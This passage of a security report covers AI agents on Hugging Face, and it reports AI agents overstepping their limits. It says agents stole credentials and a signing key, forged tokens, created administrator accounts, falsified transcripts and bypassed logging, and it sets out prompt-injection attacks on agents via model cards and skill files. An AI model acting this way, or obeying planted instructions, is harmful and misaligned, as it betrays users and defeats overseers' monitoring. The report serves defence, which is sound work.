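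Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use, and only fine-grained tokens for production systems. TechTarget reported that after the 2024 break-in at Spaces, Hugging Face planned to drop read and write tokens "in the near future", but its documentation still offers both.

Organisations on paid plans can refuse broad tokens. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes a policy that accepts only fine-grained tokens, and a stricter one that also requires an administrator to approve each token. The weaker policy checks only a token's type, so a fine-grained token with every permission switched on would presumably pass.

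Resource groups divide an organisation's repositories among teams, and each repository can belong to only one group. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* lists four roles within a group. The "contributor" role suits many programs because it lets a member create repositories and change only the ones they created.

Gating applies to individual repositories. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), for example, offers a dataset of requests for malicious code and requires manual approval of each applicant. This check covers the person who applies, but an agent using an approved applicant's token can usually download the files too.

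Hugging Face's *Service Accounts for Enterprise organizations* (2026) dates service accounts, the newest of these controls, to June 12, 2026. A service account keeps working when an employee leaves. Administrators can give it access only through fine-grained tokens, and can place it in a resource group.

The company has made smaller changes since the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announced ready-made sets of permissions on July 14, including one for reading only and one for full access. By mid-November, Hugging Face had also added passkeys, which let people sign in with a fingerprint or security key, and a way to invite outside collaborators to a single resource group. Passkeys protect a person's login but don't stop someone from using a token they have already copied.

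### Publishing without a stored token

Many teams publish models through an automated build, a job that runs on a service such as GitHub whenever the code changes. The build used to need a stored access token. Since June 2026 it can use trusted publishing instead, which Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes:

1. The owner of a hub repository records which build may publish to it. The record can specify a GitHub repository, a branch and the file that defines the build.
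2. When the build runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that describes the job.
3. The build sends this identity token to the hub and names the repository it wants to change.
4. The hub checks the signature, checks that GitHub issued the token for use at Hugging Face, and compares the job's details with the owner's record. They must match exactly.
5. The hub returns an access token that can write to that one repository for 60 minutes.

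The team has no hub password or token to store. Uploads appear under a separate system identity with a reference to the build, so the owner can tell them from staff uploads. In another version of the exchange, a build receives a read-only token that covers gated repositories its owner can already access, but not private repositories.

Trusted publishing is meant to reduce the need for long-lived credentials, according to Larson, who wrote guidance on it for the Open Source Security Foundation. It doesn't make the build itself safe. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, warns in its *Security model* that a weakness in the build can be as bad as a stolen credential. The bot hackerbot-claw attacked this kind of automated job. If it had run its code in a build with permission to publish, it could have requested a token just as the build does.

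Owners can reduce this risk by specifying the branch and build file as well as the GitHub repository, so that a job a stranger triggers from another file fails the comparison. Limiting a token to one repository probably matters more than limiting its lifetime to one hour, because an attacker can start using a stolen token well within an hour, as happened at Trivy.

### How a model card can mislead an agent

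Unlike an upload script, which carries out the steps its author wrote whatever the files contain, an agent chooses its next step based on what it reads. Its language model receives the user's request and a stranger's text as one sequence and has no reliable way to separate them. Text that exploits this to redirect an agent is called an indirect prompt injection.

An instruction in a model card (the page that describes a model) could lead an agent to publish its user's private files, as with the student's agent that read a weather dataset. If the agent carries the user's write token, its requests pass every check in the formula above, because the user's account is allowed both to read the private files and to publish.

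The experiment closest to this case is in *You Told Me to Do It* (2026). The researchers planted instructions in 500 real README files, the introductory pages of software projects, to make agents that were installing software send out private files.

Skill files are instructions, sometimes with scripts, that people download to teach an agent a task. They are harder to defend than ordinary text because the agent is supposed to follow them. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested plainly harmful instructions, such as destroying files, and instructions that might be legitimate, such as backing up a document to an outside server. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) found that hiding malicious text in skill files with invisible characters worked no better than writing it plainly.

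*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models without the user noticing. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), Nakibly and Babo collected real attacks from GitHub and replayed them against five models.

| Experiment | Source of the malicious text | Attacks that worked |
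|---|---|---|
| *You Told Me to Do It* | README files | Up to 85% |
| Schmotz and colleagues | Skill files, plainly harmful instructions | 8.5% to 68.3%, depending on the model |
| Schmotz and colleagues | Skill files, ambiguous instructions | 41% to 79%, depending on the model |
| *Poisoned Skills* | Skill files | 45% on average, up to 68.9% |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Tools, code and computer screens | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
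| Nakibly and Babo | Hidden text in GitHub issues and proposed changes | 19% on one small, fast model |

These rates measure different things. The competition counted every failed draft and required a successful attack to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. Installation guides and skill files consist of instructions, so one harmful step doesn't stand out. Several of the tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. But an attacker can rehearse privately and publish only the version that works, so an average over many attempts may understate the danger.

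Real attacks of this kind still seem rare. Nakibly and Babo found 43 in 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments on GitHub, or about one in 3.3 million. More than half targeted agents that sort reports, review code or run builds for a project, and 44% of the attacks tried to steal the agent's secrets. The count includes only attacks hidden from human readers, so it misses those in visible text.

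The researchers found even fewer attacks in READMEs, with four in the two million most popular repositories, which were two messages and their copies. A project's maintainers write its README, and they rarely want to attack their users. Model cards on hubs may contain more attacks, since anyone can register, publish a model and write its card. A hub's discussion pages are more like GitHub issues, because strangers can write there even if the repository's owner is honest.

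### Limits that contain the damage

Warning the model makes attacks less successful but does not stop them. When Schmotz and colleagues told three models that the ambiguous actions broke the rules, the average attack success rate fell from 46.8% to 26.1%. With the same warning, the rate was 43.7% when the attacker could also change the skill's short description, which the agent reads before it starts work. Language models that screened the files in advance detected most of the altered ones, but many also rejected actions that the user's policy explicitly allowed.

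Removing invisible text takes little effort and worked better. None of the replayed GitHub attacks succeeded after Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden comments. A hub could do the same for any page it sends to an agent. Malicious text in a visible paragraph or a row of data would still get through, so the agent's permissions have to limit what the agent can do after reading it.

Giving an agent its own identity, such as a service account, keeps it from inheriting all its user's permissions. Staff can then revoke the agent's access without locking out the user, and can tell from the logs which of them acted.

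Read-only access is a sensible default, and Hugging Face has partly adopted it. Its connection for AI assistants uses the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking them to outside tools. By default, the assistant can search and browse the hub, and Hugging Face lists creating repositories and running jobs as extras users must add. But the set-up instructions direct users to create an ordinary read token, which also gives access to all their private repositories. If the agent has a terminal or another way to send data out, it can leak those files without changing anything on the hub. A fine-grained token for one repository would limit the leak to that repository.

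Human approval works best for rare, important actions such as publishing. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). Many of those requests were probably harmless, but people who approve nearly everything are likely to miss a harmful request.

The hub also needs to record approvals where neither an agent nor a stranger can forge them. In 10 GitHub projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden notes that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could write a similar note, and a program that doesn't check who wrote it might accept it. They found no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they did not test whether the projects' programs check the author.

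### An agent that fine-tunes one private model

Suppose the university wants an agent to fine-tune its private forecasting model (train it further) on the public weather dataset and publish the result. Giving the agent the meteorologist's write token would be simplest, but it would also let the agent read and change everything else she can.

Signing the agent in to Hugging Face as an app would give it too much access, because the permission that lets apps read private repositories covers all of a user's personal ones. A fine-grained token can limit the agent to the single model it needs.

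Publishing is harder to limit. The agent could receive permission to create its own repositories or to write to one the university has prepared. Neither permission is strictly smaller, because each allows something the other doesn't. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions for about 30% of tasks in Microsoft's permission system and 3.2% in Google's.

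An agent with access to a private model and permission to create repositories could copy the model into a public one. Giving the agent write access to a repository prepared in advance is also risky, because write access lets it manage the repository's trusted publishers as well as upload files. Requiring a person to accept the agent's pull requests protects the official version, but if the repository is public, outsiders can see the proposed files before anyone approves them.

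The safest arrangement gives the agent no write access to the hub. The agent saves the finished model in the university's own storage, and a staff member checks the model and starts a build that publishes it.

| Step | Permission on the hub | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the private model | Read access to one repository | The agent's service account |
| Read the weather data | None, because the dataset is public | No one |
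| Train the model | None, on the university's own machines | No one |
| Check the result and start the build | None | A member of staff |
| Publish the result | Write access to one public repository for an hour | The automated build |

This works only if the agent can't edit or start the build, because an agent that can do either effectively has the build's permission to publish.

If the dataset's description contains a malicious instruction, the agent can't alter any repository with its own token, and the only private files it can read on the hub are those of the model it is training. It could still send that model out over the network. Allowing connections only to the hub would not fully prevent this, because the malicious text could supply another account's token for the upload. The university can download the model and data first, then run the training with no outside connection except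 the one to the agent's language model.

A misled agent could still train the model to behave badly in rare cases, which the person checking the result would miss with a quick test. A fine-tuned model also usually contains most of what the original learned, so publishing it discloses much of the private original even when everything goes as planned. The person checking has to judge whether the university should accept that disclosure, because this can't be settled with permission settings.

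### Are narrow permissions too much work?

People seldom remove unneeded permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one analysis in which accounts and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub build definitions had more permissions than they needed. Agents often fail to limit themselves to the permissions a task requires. Across 544 test scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with excessive permissions more than 30% of the time when a more limited one would have worked.

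*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why permissions are harder to set for agents than for ordinary programs. The developer of an ordinary program knows what it does and can list the access it needs. An agent could do almost anything, and often the only person available to write its rules is a user with no security training.

Software could write the rules instead. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a trusted service, separate from the agent, that uses the task description to predict which permissions the agent will need. The service sets them before the agent starts, so malicious text that the agent reads later can't expand them. But a task description can be vague, and an attacker may have influenced the request itself, as the survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026)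 points out. The survey recommends that evaluations of such systems also consider how often they block legitimate work and how much effort they require from users.

The objection is strongest for exploratory work, where a researcher can't list in advance every repository an agent will need to read. It is much weaker for publishing, because a team publishes to a few known repositories and has no token to renew once it has set up trusted publishing. Most exploration also involves public files, which anyone can download. Teams with little time should therefore restrict write access and access to private files first.

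### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable". The draft proposes a project to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the person it acts for, and record what it does.

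NIST intends to build on existing standards, including OAuth, which governs how services issue limited access tokens; OpenID Connect, which trusted publishing uses to prove a build's identity; and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other systems can verify. Hugging Face already uses an OAuth extension called token exchange to let a company's software obtain tokens for its employees. These tokens expire after eight hours by default and work only on the company's resources, but anyone who steals the software's secret can obtain tokens for every employee.

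The NIST paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk on the project's next steps. Even a finished standard would help a public hub mainly with honest agents, because software labels itself as an agent voluntarily and an intruder can leave the label off. Booth and colleagues limit their initial project to agents that companies run within their own systems and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work.

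## Finding, revoking and rotating leaked credentials

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a token, but the token keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it. Revoking a credential disables it, and rotating it replaces it with a new one so that programs that rely on it can keep running. Usually, neither happens until someone notices the leak.

In July, agents were the first to notice a leak of Hugging Face credentials. At 09:41 UTC on July 10, one of them found 14 working access tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, all with permission to write to the hub. The METR and Redwood investigators, whom Willison (2026) quotes, report that agents on the message board were searching for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Other agents at OpenAI had already used one exposed token on May 13 and found six on May 26.

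Revoking the 14 tokens in time might not have prevented the intrusion, since nearly anyone can register an account and upload a dataset. But the agents would then have had to register from inside a test environment, and their uploads would have come from new accounts instead of real users' established ones.

### Where credentials leak

Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner that Hugging Face uses, searched the hub's public datasets in 2026. Its chief executive, Ayrey, reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that 221,303 different credentials still worked. They came from 6,003 datasets, fewer than 1% of the total. They included 787 Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 gave administrator rights over an organisation. It was therefore not especially unlikely that agents looking for credentials would find 14 write tokens in one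 dataset.

Most of these secrets first leaked somewhere else. A programmer leaves a password in public code, someone copies millions of code files into a training dataset, and other people publish filtered or combined versions of it. Ayrey traced about 700 of the Hugging Face tokens to datasets published by someone other than the token's owner. Only 63 were in their owners' repositories, typically in a notebook, a cache file or a backup uploaded by mistake.

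This copying makes deletion nearly useless. One key that somebody pasted into a ChatGPT conversation ended up in 1,131 public datasets. Deleting the original message would leave all those copies working, but revoking the key disables every copy at once.

Some working credentials give access to little of value. Most of the 8,594 database logins in the scan seemed to belong to tutorials and side projects, and the median database of the most common type held only 2.8 MB. But the scan also found 223 GitHub tokens that allowed changes to their owners' code, and some of those owners worked on software with millions of users.

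Spaces leak credentials too. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined 972,546 applications on Hugging Face, ModelScope and a similar service called Replicate, and found 3,418 different tokens written directly into 4,846 of them. Most were in source code, but hundreds were in container images, where a scan of the repository would miss them. One official Replicate application had its team's Hugging Face token in its image, and the images of 76 other applications contained the same token.

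Owners who store a secret in the hub's settings, as recommended, can still leak it, because the application may print it in a log that anyone can read. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 applications that might do this, checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94 leaks. At that rate, about 176 of the 936 would be leaking secrets, which is few compared with the 132,853 Spaces that store secrets this way. Another 138 applications logged credentials that their visitors had typed in.

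Automated builds hold many secrets in one place. In March 2026 criminals published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different AI models. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that these versions were available for roughly 40 minutes. In that time they collected data from build machines that the security company Hudson Rock linked to 2,488 corporate domains. The criminals had stolen LiteLLM's publishing tokens through a malicious version of Trivy, the scanner that hackerbot-claw had attacked a few weeks earlier.

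### How long leaked credentials keep working

The security company GitGuardian counted 29 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to The Hacker News (2026). The total alone is a weak measure of the danger, which also depends on how many of those secrets still work and what they give access to.

GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and reported that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% still worked a year later. So fewer than one in ten of the credentials that still worked at the start of 2025 stopped working that year.

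Other searches point the same way:

- Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes credentials that still worked in July 2026, from a copy of 224 million repositories made almost a year earlier. Half had been public for more than 784 days.
- Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* reports that 88% of 10,616 complete pairs of Amazon cloud keys still worked. Where the researchers could check for a newer key on the same account, only 13.7% had one, so few owners had even started to replace the leaked key.
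- Amazon itself had flagged 929 leaked keys as compromised, some of them more than three years earlier. Every one still worked, according to Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* (2026).

The 784-day figure is too high for a typical leak, because the sample no longer included credentials whose owners had acted quickly. GitGuardian largely avoided this problem by following the same group of credentials over time. Both companies sell tools for finding secrets, so they benefit from alarming numbers, but testing whether a credential works leaves little room for interpretation. Adding the companies' totals together could count some leaks twice, because many hub datasets contain code copied from GitHub.

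### What secret scanning can and can't do

A secret scanner first looks for strings in a recognisable format. Many services make this easier by starting all their tokens with the same few characters. The scanner can then check whether a credential still works by sending a harmless request to the service that issued it, which removes most false alarms.

Hugging Face scans every upload to a public repository and emails the publisher when it finds a working secret. If the secret is a Hugging Face token and an Enterprise organisation uploaded it, the hub revokes the token immediately. Ayrey says this protection did not cover the working tokens in the scan, either because the account had no Enterprise plan or because someone had copied the token from elsewhere.

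"An alert is only the beginning," Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, told Help Net Security. When a token has been copied, the email goes to whoever published the copy instead of the token's owner. The publisher of a large code dataset can't revoke a stranger's token and may not know who owns it. Even an owner who receives the warning may ignore it.

Hugging Face issued these tokens, so it could revoke them wherever they turn up and then tell the owners. Some owners' programs would stop working, but anyone can read a token in a public dataset, and an intruder who uses it to alter a model could do far more damage than an outage. The case therefore looks strong for extending automatic revocation to every account, which might well have disabled the 14 tokens before the agents found them.

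Scanners also miss secrets that have no standard format, such as ordinary passwords. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) says that 46% of critical leaked secrets have no automatic test for whether they work. A security team that deals only with secrets confirmed to work will leave those in place.

GitHub goes further than sending an email and blocks uploads that contain secrets it recognises. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halved the rate at which those secrets reached public code. But 51.8% of the credentials that still worked were of kinds the block does not cover. Blocking would also work badly for some hub datasets, since a collection of public code may contain thousands of strangers' secrets, and its publisher would have to remove them all before uploading.

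Gu and colleagues argue that the tokens they found in Spaces show significant gaps in Hugging Face's scanning. This doesn't quite follow, because the scanner may have found some of those tokens and sent emails that nobody acted on. The hub would need better detection for any tokens the scanner missed, and automatic revocation for any it reported but nobody revoked.

### Letting anyone revoke a token

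Anyone who finds a stranger's Hugging Face token can revoke it without tracking down the owner or having any rights over the account. They submit it to a web address called the revocation endpoint. If the token is real, it stops working everywhere at once, and Hugging Face emails the owner, who has to create a new one. Researchers can submit many tokens in one request.

The endpoint gives the same reply whether or not the token was valid, so nobody can use the reply to test stolen tokens. The benefit is probably small, because a thief who submitted a valid token would get it revoked, and could test it more easily by using it, as the agents did in July. The uniform reply also means an honest finder never learns whether the report had any effect.

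Someone could abuse the endpoint to take other people's programs offline only if they already had those people's tokens, and a person with a working token can usually do more harm than revoking it would.

The endpoint works only for Hugging Face's own tokens. An organisation's administrators can block a token from the organisation's repositories, but the token still works everywhere else. Only the owner or the issuing service can revoke an Amazon key or a database password found in a dataset. Truffle Security has asked services to offer bulk revocation, since emailing the owners of 221,303 credentials one by one isn't realistic.

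### Rotation after a break-in

After an intrusion, the defender has to deal with many credentials at once, and the order matters:

1. List every credential that the intruder could have read.
2. Revoke them, starting with those that give the most access.
3. Replace any signing keys on the list.
4. Invalidate the tokens made with the old keys, along with any accounts or access rules that the intruder created.
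5. Rebuild every machine that could leak the new secrets, and only then give it new ones.
6. Try the old credentials and confirm that every service refuses them.

The list should include every secret the intruder could have read, because logs often don't show which ones were read. In July 2026, Hugging Face's list was long enough that the company used AI tools to compile it, according to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which reprints part of the company's account. Hugging Face also began rotating secrets beyond those it knew were affected, as a precaution.

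The fourth step is easy to forget because access created with a credential can remain after the credential is revoked. On June 26, agents at OpenAI used an administrator token to create a permanent user account in the company's package store. Revoking the token would have left that account in place. By July 20, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On a hub, a stolen write token may similarly let a thief add a trusted publisher to a repository, so the owner should check for that after revoking the token.

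Operators have to rebuild a compromised machine before putting new secrets on it, because the attacker's software can steal those too. When the agents' program started on a Hugging Face worker, it uploaded the node's temporary credentials, and it could have uploaded a new password just as easily. Operators can revoke the old credentials before the rebuild, but programs that need them will stop working until they get new ones.

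Hugging Face got a partial outside check of its list on July 20, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on another service. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already rotated two of those credentials. This helped the companies realise they were investigating the same attack, but two matches can't show that the list was complete.

### When the intruder can make tokens

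When a program presents an ordinary Hugging Face access token, the hub looks it up in its records, so deleting the record makes the token useless.

Many internal systems use signed tokens instead. Each token records whom it represents, which services it is for and when it expires, and carries a digital signature made with a secret signing key. The receiving service checks the signature with a matching public key, without looking anything up. This is fast, but the service may have no simple way to cancel a single token before it expires.

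Gu and colleagues found that Hugging Face did not invalidate the signed tokens that gave access to a Space when the Space's name passed to a new owner. Someone who had created a token earlier could use it to enter the new owner's application.

Theft of the signing key is much worse, because the thief can make new tokens without going through the hub. Responders can't revoke these tokens one by one because the hub has no record of them, and the thief can replace any that responders find. In July the agents stole a Hugging Face signing key from a cluster's stored secrets. By 09:50 on July 12 they had a forged token that worked on the hub's internal storage service, and they used a forged token to download the 731 MB CyberGym file. A service that checks permissions separately can still reject a forged token, and Hugging Face did not find that every service would have accepted the agents' tokens.

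The remedy for a stolen signing key is to replace it and make every service stop trusting the old one. Services normally accept both keys until the old tokens expire, so that legitimate users aren't interrupted. After a theft, that overlap gives the intruder more time to use forged tokens. Ending it early invalidates those tokens, along with legitimate users' tokens signed with the old key.

Some services also store a copy of the list of trusted keys and refresh it only every few hours. According to trackr.live, each service therefore remains exposed until it drops the old key, and few companies have recorded how long this takes. Expiry dates give weak protection here because a forger chooses the date on a forged token. They help only if services refuse tokens with unusually long lifetimes.

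Agents stole the signing key for OpenAI's package store on July 13. Six days later, another model found the leftover key material, and the store still accepted an administrator token made with it. Because the old key was still valid, the agents didn't need a hidden program on the machine to get back in.

A hub can make its signing key harder to steal by keeping it in a key management service, which signs tokens without releasing the key. An intruder who takes over the program that issues tokens could still request signatures, so trackr.live recommends a separate signing program that limits whom a token can represent, which services it works for and how long it lasts. Every signature then requires a network request, and the hub can't issue tokens if the key service is down. But responders could cut off the intruder's access to the service instead of replacing the key everywhere.

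### How short a token's life should be

In July, a worker first exposed its credentials at 04:38, and they appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. Short-lived credentials might have expired by then.

Suppose a token lasts for a time L and leaks at a random moment in its life. The time it has left is then equally likely to be anything from zero to L. The chance that it is still valid after a delay t is

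1-t/L

for t less than L, and zero otherwise. The average time left for whoever receives it after the delay, counting expired tokens as zero, is

(L-t)²/(2L)

| Token lifetime | Chance it still works after 26 minutes | Average time left for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0% | None |
| 30 minutes | 13% | 16 seconds |
| 1 hour, as in trusted publishing | 57% | 10 minutes |
| 8 hours | 95% | 3.6 hours |
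| 24 hours, as for the storage driver in July | 98% | 11.6 hours |

If the token's lifetime is cut from 24 hours to one hour, it will probably still work when a second agent receives it. But that agent will have about 10 minutes on average to use it, instead of almost 12 hours, which matters if an attack needs many steps.

These numbers overstate the benefit of short lifetimes for two reasons. First, the agent that first reads a token can use it immediately, so the 26-minute delay protects only against the agents it shares the token with. Second, tokens may not leak at random moments. If a worker receives a new one-hour token for each job and opens a malicious file right away, the token leaks with almost an hour left and will outlast the delay. A token for a preview job should therefore expire when the job ends.

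Short token lifetimes also fail if the intruder can keep reading each new token as it arrives. The program that the agents installed on the workers could have done this, and so could an agent that kept exploiting the same file-reading flaw. The hub has to cut off the intruder's access before expiry dates can help.

### The 2024 exposure of Spaces secrets

Hugging Face had been through a large credential rotation before. According to BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets*, the company detected unauthorised access to its Spaces platform in the week of May 27, 2024. It suspected that intruders had read some of the secrets stored there, but did not say how many users this affected. It revoked the Hugging Face tokens among those secrets and emailed their owners. It couldn't revoke keys to other companies' services, so it asked users to refresh any key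 or token.

TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* notes that this was the second exposure in six months. In December 2023, Lasso Security found more than 1,600 exposed Hugging Face tokens that put 723 organisations at risk, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* lists the changes Hugging Face announced. The table compares them with the situation in 2026.

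| Change announced in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Abolish tokens that belong to whole organisations | Done |
| Keep Spaces secrets in a key management service | Done |
| Make fine-grained tokens the default | Done in 2024 |
| Find leaked tokens and invalidate them proactively | Partly done, with automatic revocation only for Enterprise organisations |
| Retire the older read and write tokens | Not done, as the hub still offers both |

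The two unfinished changes matter most for the leaks found since, because many of the exposed tokens had write access and most owners still have to revoke their tokens themselves. The company had said it would retire the older tokens once fine-grained tokens could do everything the older ones could, so missing features may explain part of the delay.

### Outages and labour

Owners leave leaked credentials in place partly because replacing them can break programs that use them. A company may have copied one database password into a dozen programs over several years, and nobody remembers them all. If an engineer revokes it, the forgotten programs fail, which can cause an outage for customers. GitGuardian gives fear of such outages as the reason teams don't rotate credentials.

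In a planned rotation, engineers can avoid most of the trouble by creating the new credential first, moving each program to it, and revoking the old one once nothing uses it. After a theft, they can't safely wait that long. They have to weigh the outage that immediate revocation would certainly cause against damage that may never happen, and the figures for old leaks suggest that many choose to do nothing.

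Giving each program its own credentials makes leaked ones easier to revoke, because revoking one doesn't affect the others. Tools that show what a leaked key can access let a team with hundreds of leaks start with the keys that control whole accounts. But some secrets can't be traced to an owner. Hudson Rock found passwords and cloud keys in the LiteLLM archive with no company name, email address or server name attached, so nobody knows whom to warn.

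After the July intrusion, Hugging Face recommended that users rotate their access tokens but did not force everyone to. Revoking every token would have broken a vast number of scripts and builds, and the company had found no tampering with users' public files. The decision was defensible, but most of the people who needed to rotate their tokens probably did not. If most owners leave a publicly exposed key working for years, they are unlikely to replace one that only might have leaked.

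Automatic rotation reduces the work of replacing credentials after a leak. A program that already fetches a new token every hour will keep running when the old one stops working, but if a program uses a fixed password, someone has to find and change it. Automatic rotation takes effort to set up, and it adds another service that can fail, the one that issues the tokens. Even so, Hugging Face named short-lived credentials among its priorities after the attack.

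## Detecting intruders and misuse of public repositories

Defenders don't know to rotate a stolen credential until they notice the theft. The July agents read their first secrets from a Hugging Face worker at 04:38 UTC on a Saturday and took their last recorded action at 14:14 on the Monday, nearly 58 hours later. Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the intrusion, but the alert did not reach on-call staff quickly enough.

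### What a hub should record

A single log entry is rarely enough to show an intrusion or misuse. A worker that starts a command shell may be running a file converter, and a user who signs in from a new address may be on holiday. Security teams therefore look for combinations of events, which requires several kinds of record.

| Record | What it should contain | A combination that suggests an intrusion |
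|---|---|---|
| Token use | The account, the address and the action | One address tries the tokens of several unrelated accounts within minutes |
| Repository changes | Who changed which files, and with which token | A long-quiet account uploads a dataset from a new address, and the worker that opens it behaves oddly |
| Worker processes | Each program a worker starts, and what started it | A worker starts a shell and then searches for credentials |
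| Cloud and cluster requests | The identity behind each request, and whether it succeeded | A worker's identity tries to list stored secrets soon after an unusual upload |
| Outbound connections | Destination, time and volume | A worker encodes some data and then contacts a site it has never used before |

Elastic recommends watching for most of the behaviour in the last three rows. The first two rows are based on what the agents did in July, when they tested 14 strangers' tokens and uploaded through real users' accounts.

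Software can connect these records only if they have something in common, such as a job number. The hub's queue already lists which dataset each worker should be reading. If every log entry included the job number, an upload at 04:35 and an unusual file read at 04:38 would appear side by side.

Many of Elastic's rules look for unexpected programs starting on a worker. Those rules would have missed the first theft in July, because the preview software read the worker's settings without starting another program. To catch this kind of theft, a hub also has to log when the preview software opens sensitive files. The list of such files can be short, since a program that builds tables does not need to open the file containing its own settings.

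Refused requests are especially useful for detecting intruders. A preview worker runs the same software all day, so it should never request anything it isn't allowed to access. Hugging Face's credential store and clusters refused 84 requests from the July agents, and each refusal could have raised an alert.

Logs can also expose forged tokens that pass every signature check. If the hub logs each signed token it issues, it can raise an alert when a service receives a token that isn't in the log.

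Intruders may try to stay out of the logs or falsify them, as some of the July agents did with their transcripts at OpenAI. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale's analysis for the security company SecureLayer7, reports that on Hugging Face's side, agents often sent results over low-level connections that bypass the logging in ordinary web software. A hub should therefore record connections on the network itself and store the logs where a worker can't change them.

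### How Hugging Face noticed the July agents

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts by urgency. In its July notice, the company credits this system with separating real signals from "the daily noise" and says that correlating several signals revealed the compromise.

The alert did not bring a quick response. Hatagale and the security company Miggo report that the system combined the signals correctly but rated the result too low to page the on-call staff. noze instead reports that the signals were never combined during the attack. Hatagale and Miggo are probably right, because their version fits Hugging Face's notice and explains why the company changed its paging.

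It is unclear how much of the 58 hours passed before the alert, and how much between the alert and the response. The agents first ran their own commands on a worker at 16:07 on Saturday, and at 19:53 they created the privileged container that gave them control of a node. If the first command had triggered a page, responders would have had almost four hours to isolate the worker before the agents created the container.

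Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day. This addresses the delay, since the break-in began on a weekend, but it helps only if the system rates the right signals as high-severity.

Language models can speed up that rating. Elastic says AI agents cut the time its security team needs to triage an alert from 30 minutes to under 3. It also replayed the July intrusion through its alert-sorting product, which grouped the events as a single attack. Elastic built the replay from public reports and mock data, so it shows how the product works but not how often it would miss a real intrusion.

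A triage model also reads text that an intruder may have written. The July agents could hide messages inside error messages, and an intruder could use error messages to tell the model that an alert is harmless. A hub can limit the damage by setting a fixed minimum alert rating for the most dangerous events, such as the creation of a privileged container. The model can then raise an alert's rating but never lower it below that minimum.

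### Why most alerts are false

An invented example shows why sorting alerts is hard. Suppose a hub records 10 million events a day, of which 3,900 are hostile, about the daily average for the July agents. Its detector flags 10% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Then:

false alerts = (10,000,000 - 3,900) × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

true alerts = 3,900 × 0.1 = 390

Under 4% of the alerts are real, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events. Checking every alert at 30 minutes each would take about 5,200 hours of work a day, or 650 people on eight-hour shifts. At 3 minutes each, it would still take 65 people, so a hub this size has to automate most of the checking or raise fewer alerts.

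A hub can reduce false alarms by requiring a second signal. For example, it could check each event against a separate record of the same activity, such as the network log, and alert only if both look suspicious. If each check wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events, and their errors are unrelated, both will flag a harmless event one time in a million.

| Rule | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share that are real |
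|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 10,000 | 390 | 3.8% |
| Two signals with unrelated errors | 10 | 39 | 80% |
| Two signals, where 5% of the first check's false alarms also fool the second | 500 | 39 | 7% |
| The same, but the second check confirms half of the true alerts | 500 | 195 | 28% |

The improvement in the second row depends heavily on the errors being unrelated, but they often are related. For example, when engineers release a new version of the preview software, workers may start unfamiliar programs and contact unfamiliar addresses on the same afternoon. In the third row, even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit. Hostile signals also tend to occur together, as the last row assumes, because an intruder who steals a credential usually uses it.

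Requiring two signals means missing 99% of hostile events in the second row, but defenders only need to catch enough of them to discover the intruder. If the 39 true alerts were spread evenly over a day, one would arrive about every 37 minutes.

Because the agents try everything, defenders have more chances to notice them. Delinea counted 271 actions in the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems. If an intruder needed only that many, and each had a 1% chance of raising an alert, the chance of raising none would be 0.99^271, or about 7%. A more skilful agent would waste fewer actions and be harder to detect. The calculation assumes that the hub records every action in a form its detector can judge. If the hub keeps no record of some part of its network, an intruder can act there any number of times without raising an alert.

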